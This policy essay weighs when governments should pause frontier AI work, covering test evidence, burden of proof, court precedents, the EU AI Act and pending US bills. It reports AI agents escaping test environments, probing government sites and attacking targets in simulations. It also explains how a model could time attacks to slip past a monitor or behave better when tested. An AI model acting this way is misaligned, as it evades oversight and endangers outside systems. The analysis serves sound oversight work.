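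OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but gave no figure. Some of the cost is permanent, because the company now monitors its more capable models much more closely during training and testing. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the models being monitored.

OpenAI paused training in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called this the second pause in three months and linked it to other incidents, in which agents had probed government websites. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

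During that pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI did so because its researchers had safety concerns, and it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. There is no sign that OpenAI ever released the model. But AISI had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so dropping one model evidently didn't delay the next for long.

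In an August post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause came after the company disclosed in July that its models had carried out break-ins.

Anthropic's longer delay began in November and had not ended by early December. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. It said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. It is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and has held back the general release of some models until it can detect misuse better. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*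 reported that Amodei wrote of "costly delays", again without a figure.

These pauses show that a large developer can stop important work for days or weeks and survive, but a government order would probably cost more. The companies chose when to stop, what to exempt and when they had done enough, and they kept selling their products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, shortly before its share sale.

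Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it will decide when the work is ready. That is a good reason not to treat the six weeks as a measurement. The jump in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement is poor evidence too, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus in October.

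A company that holds back a model alone can also lose ground to its rivals. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. An industry-wide pause would have spared Anthropic most of that loss, since its rivals would have had to wait too.

### How much harm a pause would prevent

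A pause can do little harm because it has little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic can make up most of the lost time because its other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei accepts that smaller research projects will make up some of the delay, but by no means all.

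In Lifland's forecasting model, Amodei's proposed speed limit, the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new AI model can help build the next, has a much larger effect. Applying the wait to every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland favours a long pause. But the comparison suggests that the choice of which activities to pause can matter more than the length of the pause.

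If a pause only delays a harm by three months, e is close to zero, but e rises if people use that time to repair the model, strengthen defences or negotiate. OpenAI used its 11 days to find and fix ways that agents could escape its systems, and that work is a much better reason to assign a high e than the length of the pause.

Lifland himself proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. His proposal relies on an early pause making an agreement more likely, which would raise e in the rule far above what the pause could achieve by itself. Model tests provide little evidence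 about whether he is right, since that depends on Chinese politics.

### How large the harm could be

Hacking is the easiest harm to estimate because we can compare it with past attacks. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, a destructive program that Russia released in 2017, at about $10 billion. Amodei's scenario of AI agents hijacking much of the internet would cost hundreds of billions. That figure is an informed guess about something that has never happened, but people can at least debate which systems would fail and for how long.

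Suppose such an attack would do $300 billion of damage, and a pause would prevent half of it at a cost of $30 billion. The pause would then be worth its cost only if the probability of an attack were above 20%. A government worried only about economic damage would therefore need fairly good evidence to justify a pause.

Biological weapons could be far worse. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. That figure is a reasonable guide to how bad a pandemic can be, but not to how likely a model is to enable someone to start one.

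No measurable event is comparable to a permanent loss of control over AI, so every figure for L in that case is a guess. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to disclose every serious risk, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely or how large the harm is. But after giving that warning, Anthropic would find it awkward to tell a court that such a harm is too fanciful to consider.

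When L is very large, the rule favors a pause whatever the test result. In the invented example with e at 0.5, this happens when L is above about 1,850, because even after a negative result, a 2% chance of so much harm outweighs the cost of a pause. When L is below about 100, the harm is too small to justify a pause even after a positive result. The test can change the decision only between those two values.

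Some people think the loss from human extinction should be treated as unbounded. If L is unbounded, p* falls to zero, so any possibility of danger justifies a pause and there is no point in testing. This fits the position of campaigners who would stop the industry with or without a bad test result, but they shouldn't cite a test as though their conclusion depended on it.

### The precautionary argument and its limits

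A more moderate version of this reasoning doesn't need an infinite L. Its best-known statement is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. Under the Declaration, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. For AI, the argument is that it makes sense to risk a mistaken pause rather than a missed danger, because a government can lift a pause but can't reverse a pandemic or regain control of a system that has escaped for good.

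The usual objection is that this reasoning would justify stopping almost any new technology, because someone can imagine it causing a catastrophe and nobody can prove that the chance is zero. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein strengthened the objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each has its own risks. A pause might let an authoritarian state build powerful AI first, or leave the world without a tool that could have stopped the next pandemic, and those outcomes might be irreversible too.

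The objection defeats the strict version of the principle, but it doesn't show that pausing and continuing are equally risky. Suppose a pause has probability q of causing a catastrophe as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. The harm is then the same on both sides of the comparison, so its size cancels out. Ignoring ordinary costs, the pause is worth ordering if p × e is greater than q, where p is the chance of danger and e is the share of the harm a pause would prevent. If p is 39% and e is a tenth, q would have to be below about 4%. After a negative test result, q would have to be below about 0.2%, so the result can again change whether a pause is justified.

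Both p × e and q are hard to estimate, and a person who distrusts governments or fears China will choose a higher q than one who fears the AI companies. The rule can't settle that disagreement, but applying it requires both sides to state how likely they think each catastrophe is.

A government can also limit L to the harm the test is about. AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers in simulations is evidence of a danger to computer networks. A government that used it to justify a pause should count the damage such attacks could do. If it wants to count extinction as well, it needs an argument for how such attacks would lead to it.

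### A short pause to run a better test

Most of these problems are easier if the first pause is short. In February 2025, shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. He later called the decision to wait "painful", because the company was raising money and its rivals were preparing releases. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

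The company gave up only a week to avoid either risking a serious mistake by ignoring the warning or losing a product by cancelling the model over a false alarm.

The invented example shows how to value a second test. If a pause would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the 39% chance of danger falls short of the 50% threshold. Testers might then run a second test that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are independent of the first's. The government should order the full pause if the result is positive, which raises the probability of danger to 88%, but not if it is negative, which lowers the probability to 21%.

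The second test will be positive about 26% of the time. When it is, the full pause prevents about 35 of expected harm (0.88 × 0.1 × 400) at a cost of 20, for a gain of about 15. The test is therefore worth about 0.26 × 15, or 4. If the full pause lasts six months and costs the same every week, the government could pause the whole industry for up to five weeks while it waits for the result before the wait cost more than the test is worth.

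More testing isn't always worth waiting for. If a pause would prevent half the harm, the threshold for ordering one is only 10%, so the government should order the full pause even if the second test is negative. It would be better to start the pause immediately and test during it. A second test is also worth much less if it repeats the first one's mistakes, for instance by using the same misconfigured network.

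Frequent short pauses can be expensive. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and testers make errors at the rates in the example. Testers would flag about 1.5 models a year, of which roughly one would be safe. That is one flagged model for about every eight months of normal releases. If each one led to a six-month industry-wide pause, the industry would be stopped almost half the time, compared with about 6% of the time if each led to two weeks of further tests.

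A two-week pause can disrupt work for longer than two weeks. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to check each part of its research separately before restarting it, and some parts were still waiting when the two-week training pause ended. If businesses expect regular pauses, they will plan around them, and developers may rush to release a model before the next one.

Officials could keep renewing a short pause until it becomes a long one that they never had to justify. Anthropic can extend its own delay for as long as it likes, because no other company has to wait. A government could make every developer wait that long, so it should say at the start which test would end the pause and set a date on which the order expires unless new evidence supports it.

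## Who must prove what, and to what standard

A two-week test will often leave officials unsure whether a model is dangerous. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be to count as conclusive.

### How the law treats products and drugs

Companies can sell most products in the United States without anyone's permission. If a toaster seems to cause fires, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must show that it is dangerous before banning it. But before a company can sell a new drug, it must use clinical trials to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works.

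At the FDA, who must prove what depends on the product. Since 1994, the agency has had to show that a dietary supplement is unsafe before banning it. Ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight, stayed on sale until 2004, by which time the FDA had received thousands of reports of harm, including strokes and deaths. If ephedra had been regulated as a new drug, its makers would have needed successful trials before selling it.

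Thalidomide is the best-known case of a regulator stopping a drug without proof of harm. The sedative was already popular in Europe when a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the company's evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American.

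The drug nearly reached the market anyway, because under the law at the time an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey had to keep restarting the 60-day period by declaring the application incomplete. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962, but one of the AI bills now before Congress would create something similar.

The drug rule can also keep good products from people who need them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year. Opponents of government approval for AI expect the same effect on new models.

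### Two escapes in twenty attempts

A weak test result can lead to opposite outcomes under the two rules. Suppose a law forbids any model that escapes from a test environment in more than 10% of attempts, and whichever side has the burden must prove its case with 95% confidence. In testing, a model escapes in 2 of 20 attempts.

Whichever side has the burden of proof loses. If the government has it, the developer can release the model, because the government would need at least five escapes in 20 attempts to prove that the true rate is above 10%. If the developer has it, the government can block the model. The developer would have lost even if the model had never escaped, because a model with a 10% escape rate would get through 20 attempts without escaping about 12% of the time. The developer would need at least 29 attempts with no escapes.

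Every result from zero to four escapes in 20 attempts means release under one rule and a halt under the other. With 200 attempts, only results from 13 to 27 escapes are inconclusive, which narrows the range from 0%–20% of attempts to 6.5%–13.5%. At AISI's average of $10 per hacking attempt, the larger test would cost $2,000 instead of $200. When the dangerous behaviour is fairly common, paying for a larger test is much easier than settling who should bear the burden of proof.

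The burden of proof matters most when the standard is high, because a high standard makes more results inconclusive. Suppose instead that the side more likely to be right wins. After two escapes in 20, someone who began by thinking that all escape rates were equally likely would put the chance that the true rate is above 10% at about 65%. The government would then win whichever side had the burden.

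The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have most of the evidence. If the government must prove danger, a developer gains by granting access late or withholding its internal results. Missing evidence hurts the developer's own case when it must prove safety instead. However, officials can abuse this rule by repeatedly asking for more tests, which a large company can afford for much longer than a small one.

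### A pause order in an American court

Three judgments from the early 1980s are a good guide to how American courts would treat a pause order. In a hypothetical case, Congress has let the Commerce Department stop AI work that poses a significant risk. The department's testers spend two weeks on one company's model with the safeguards off, and the model attacks outside targets in 60 of 500 simulated runs. The department then orders every frontier developer to stop training and releasing models for six months.

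The first judgment is about benzene, which causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence that much higher levels were dangerous, but little evidence about levels near 10 parts per million. It reasoned that nobody knew a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

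In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit. Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that OSHA first had to find that the old limit probably left workers facing a significant risk. Some campaigners for an AI pause make an argument similar to OSHA's, that everyone should stop because nobody knows what level of ability is safe. Under the benzene ruling, this argument could not replace a finding of significant risk. The Commerce Department would need evidence about models as companies use them, with safeguards on.

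But Stevens didn't ask for certainty. He thought a reasonable person could well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, and he let agencies make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. OSHA also didn't have to wait for deaths. If the tested model attacked outside targets even occasionally with its safeguards on, the department could probably meet this standard for that model, but it would have no such evidence about the other companies' models.

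The second case concerned a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled the rule because manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that drivers could easily detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation because the agency had not explained why it could not require airbags only.

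An agency must explain how the facts led to its decision and address obvious alternatives. The Commerce Department would have to explain why it paused the whole industry instead of blocking only the tested model or ordering the same test for the others. It might have a good answer if all the companies used the same dangerous training method. But it could not just cite uncertainty, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm* that an agency acting before the data settle a question must explain its judgement.

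The third case most closely resembles a pause based on a test. In 1982 the CPSC banned a foam insulation that gives off formaldehyde. It estimated the cancer risk from an experiment in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal cancer after breathing much more formaldehyde than people usually breathe at home. In *Gulf South Insulation v. CPSC* (1983), a federal appeals court threw out the ban. The judges thought one experiment of that size could not support a precise estimate, because 20 more or fewer cancers would have changed the result drastically. They also criticised the CPSC's measurements of real homes, because many came from houses whose owners had complained.

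The small sample would be less of a problem for the pause order than the test conditions, which are comparable to the rats' high dose. If the 500 runs were independent, the model's true attack rate in those scenarios would be about 9% to 15%. But testers had switched off the safeguards and designed the scenarios to provoke an attack, so the department would need some way to estimate how often the model would attack in ordinary use. If it had no such method, the developers could argue that the department had repeated the CPSC's mistake.

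Some case law would also support the department. In another 1983 case, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. And all three regulators had issued permanent rules, while a government might need an AI order for only a few weeks.

Courts have accepted less evidence for a temporary order. In 1975 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended most uses of two pesticides, heptachlor and chlordane, while it decided whether to ban them. An appeals court largely upheld the suspension in 1976. The court required only a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two a full decision would take, and pesticide law put the burden of proving safety on the manufacturer. Congress could write an AI law the same way.

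These protections would have been little help to Anthropic in June 2026, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission already has the kind of power American lawmakers are debating. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can then require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

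Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk when its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a Europe-wide danger. It can also restrict or withdraw a model where "necessary and appropriate", and the article doesn't attach the "concern" wording to that power. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

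These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have used them to take any model off the market. They concern particular models on the European market, so the Commission would need another legal basis to stop a company from training its next model in California.

If the Commission withdrew a model, the provider could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which have long accepted precautionary measures. In 1998 EU governments banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth. The governments feared that bacteria would become resistant and make related human medicines useless. Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, pointed out that the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate danger to people.

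The court upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). It ruled that authorities can take precautionary measures without conclusive proof of a risk, but not if the risk is purely hypothetical. They need adequate scientific support for the risk and a thorough assessment by experts, and they must explain any disagreement with their scientific advisers.

By this standard, 60 attacks in 500 simulated runs would probably be enough for a temporary restriction on the tested model, since the risk is clearly more than a guess. The case for stopping the other companies would be weaker, though another ruling the court made on the same day might support it. In a case brought by Alpharma, the maker of bacitracin zinc, the court upheld the ban on that antibiotic too, even though the EU had not asked its scientific committee for an opinion on it. The judges accepted this only as an exception,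 because the authorities had enough other scientific evidence about how resistance spreads. A government that knew why one model was dangerous might use similar reasoning for models that testers had not examined.

### Three bills in Congress

Three American bills differ on whether a test result could justify an order. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a developer from training, releasing or internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk, present or impending, of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

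The Secretary could use test results as evidence. The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within another 30. At that hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order, which the bill does not define. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

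A court could not consider whether the evidence was good enough until the final order, so a developer might have to stop for 45 days first. If that stop covered all of Anthropic's models, the company would lose more than $8 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. After the final order, the court would apply the standard from *State Farm*.

Each finding would have to concern a particular developer's model, so to pause the whole industry, the Secretary would need to issue a separate order for each company, with evidence about its model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, adds that no federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. The president could not avoid these limits by issuing his own order, although an administration might claim to be acting for a different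 reason.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. The definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra could not trigger an order.

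The bill is less clear about the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test. OpenAI could argue that the whole incident was part of structured testing, and the government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. Since the most serious known incidents of 2026 began in tests, Congress would need to settle this question before relying on the bill.

The bill's sponsors describe a wider power than its text creates. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the government could shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". A test might well show that a model can cause such harm, but the bill's text allows a shutdown only after an incident has happened. Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) criticised lawmakers' kill-switch proposals for leaving unclear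 who would use the switch and when its use would be justified.

The third bill, the American AI Security Act, would delay a release even without a bad test result. Developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models before releasing or substantially modifying them, MeriTalk reported. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious hacking or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations.

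But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This resembles the automatic approval that Kelsey had to work around in 1960. The rule protects developers from an agency that never decides, but it also rewards those whose models are hard to test quickly. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, says the bill isn't about stopping AI, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

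| Bill | What lets the government act | Who must prove what | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A finding that a developer's model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside testing | The Homeland Security Secretary must determine that it happened, with no stated standard of proof | None |
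| American AI Security Act | A planned release or major change of a covered model | The developer must hand over the model and follow the NSA's recommendations | 30 days, plus up to 30 more |

The fines might not deter a large company. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, while the maximum fine for a violation would be $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million under the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act would also allow up to 10 years in prison for anyone who deliberately broke an order.

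None of these bills is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. PolicyRisk's *HR9917* (2026) shows that the AI Kill Switch Act gained cosponsors from both parties until at least October but records no votes on it. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, went to two House committees. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

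### Making the developer argue for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plant operators already have to write them. Belfield suggests that frontier developers submit one before training a model, covering the abilities they expect it to have, their security and their testing plans. At first the safety case would only inform the government. Eventually regulators could forbid a training run if the developer had not convinced them that the risk was low, as they already can with rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

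Belfield's proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer earlier than any of the three bills does. Altman and Brockman's November statement is somewhat similar, because a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

A safety case for a model that can hack might go as follows:

1. The model tries to attack an outside target in at most one in 10,000 tasks.
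2. A monitor catches at least 99% of these attempts in time to stop them.
3. At most one task in a million therefore leads to an attack that nobody stops.
4. An attack of this kind would do limited damage, because the model has no access to important systems.

Tests can support the first two claims. The developer would need about 30,000 clean runs for the first and about 300 simulated attacks, all caught, for the second. Even if both claims are true, customers who give the model a million tasks a day might see one successful attack daily, so the developer would have to rely heavily on the fourth claim.

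The step from the first two claims to the third can also be challenged. It assumes that the monitor is just as good at catching the attacks the model chooses to make. A model that could predict when the monitor would fail might attack only then, which would make the success rate much higher than one in a million. One advantage of a safety case is that the developer has to write this assumption down, so a regulator can ask for a test of it.

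Companies that sign Europe's voluntary code of practice already agree to something similar. Before they put a model on the market, they are to give the Commission a report explaining why its risks are acceptable. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers pay licensed outside organisations to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. These organisations would report an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would still have to justify a halt.

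### Would the rule ban frontier AI for good?

Critics can object that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe. If the law demands such proof, regulators will have to refuse every model, and a rule that sounds like ordinary product safety regulation will be a permanent ban. Anthropic has admitted that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not appear possible today, which supports this objection.

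The usual reply is that a safety case has to show acceptable risk, not zero risk. Drug makers have to prove safety, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are not approved, yet the FDA still approves about 50 new drugs a year. Many of these have serious side effects, which the agency accepts because it expects the benefits to be greater.

The FRONTIER Act uses a similar test when outsiders judge a large developer's safety measures, which must be good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could meet that standard, but perhaps too easily. If it expected its model to cure most cancers, it could justify a considerable chance of disaster. A stricter law could set a maximum allowed probability for each kind of catastrophe, however large the benefits.

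Some models could also pass because they are too weak to do much harm. Meta's Muse Spark completed none of the runs on Irregular's hacking benchmark, so Meta could argue that the model would be little help to an attacker. But Meta would have to show that it had tried hard to get the model to succeed.

This reply works less well for loss of control. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better. If testers can't detect this, as METR fears for future models, developers of the most capable models may be unable to make a convincing safety case, and the rule would then ban those models until the science improves.

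The objection is therefore partly right, but it counts against the rule only if someone can responsibly release such models without a convincing safety case. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Under a safety-case law, he would also have to convince a regulator.

### A small order on weak evidence

A government doesn't have to choose between ignoring a weak result and stopping the industry. It could act on weak evidence with a short, narrow order and require more evidence as the order becomes longer or wider. The FRONTIER Act works partly like this, with its provisional and final orders. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider making companies able to respond to a credible risk in stages, for example by slowing a model down or disabling one ability before shutting it off. A graded scheme might look like this:

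| Order | Evidence needed | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one model's release and test it again | One credible result from a two-week test | After 2 to 6 weeks |
| Stop all use of that model, including inside the company | An independent second test that finds the danger with normal safeguards on | After 90 days, unless new evidence supports renewal |
| Test every comparable model before release | Good reason to think other companies' models share the danger | For each company, when its model passes |
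| Pause every frontier developer | The same danger in several companies' models, and no quick way to tell which are safe | After 90 days at most, unless new evidence supports renewal |

The evidence gets stronger down the table because a mistake gets more expensive.

The burden of proof can also shift from the testers to the developer. Testers might need only a credible result to justify the first delay. The developer, which knows its safeguards best, would then have to show that they contain the danger. If it did so convincingly, the government would have to allow the model's release or find better evidence. After AISI's simulations, for example, OpenAI would have had to show how often GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets with its classifiers on. This would be fair because only OpenAI could easily have produced that evidence.

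A pause campaigner might object that a graded scheme is too slow. If a model could escape during the second test, they might argue, the government should stop the company from using it internally before the result arrives. The scheme could allow this for dangers that might become irreversible within days, as long as the order expired quickly. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exception that would let the Secretary skip advance notice when the danger was too close.

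An expiry date on a pause order puts the burden of proof back on the government. The AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, so a developer would have to persuade officials or judges to end an order that officials could leave in place by doing nothing. Orders under the FRONTIER Act do expire, but the act sets no limit on renewals, so an independent body should check whether the evidence for each one is really new.

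Published reasons would help outsiders judge whether an order was justified, but the FRONTIER Act would not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, only final ones. Congress would get a copy of a provisional order within three days. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill the government could have imposed it by provisional order and lifted it without having to publish the order.
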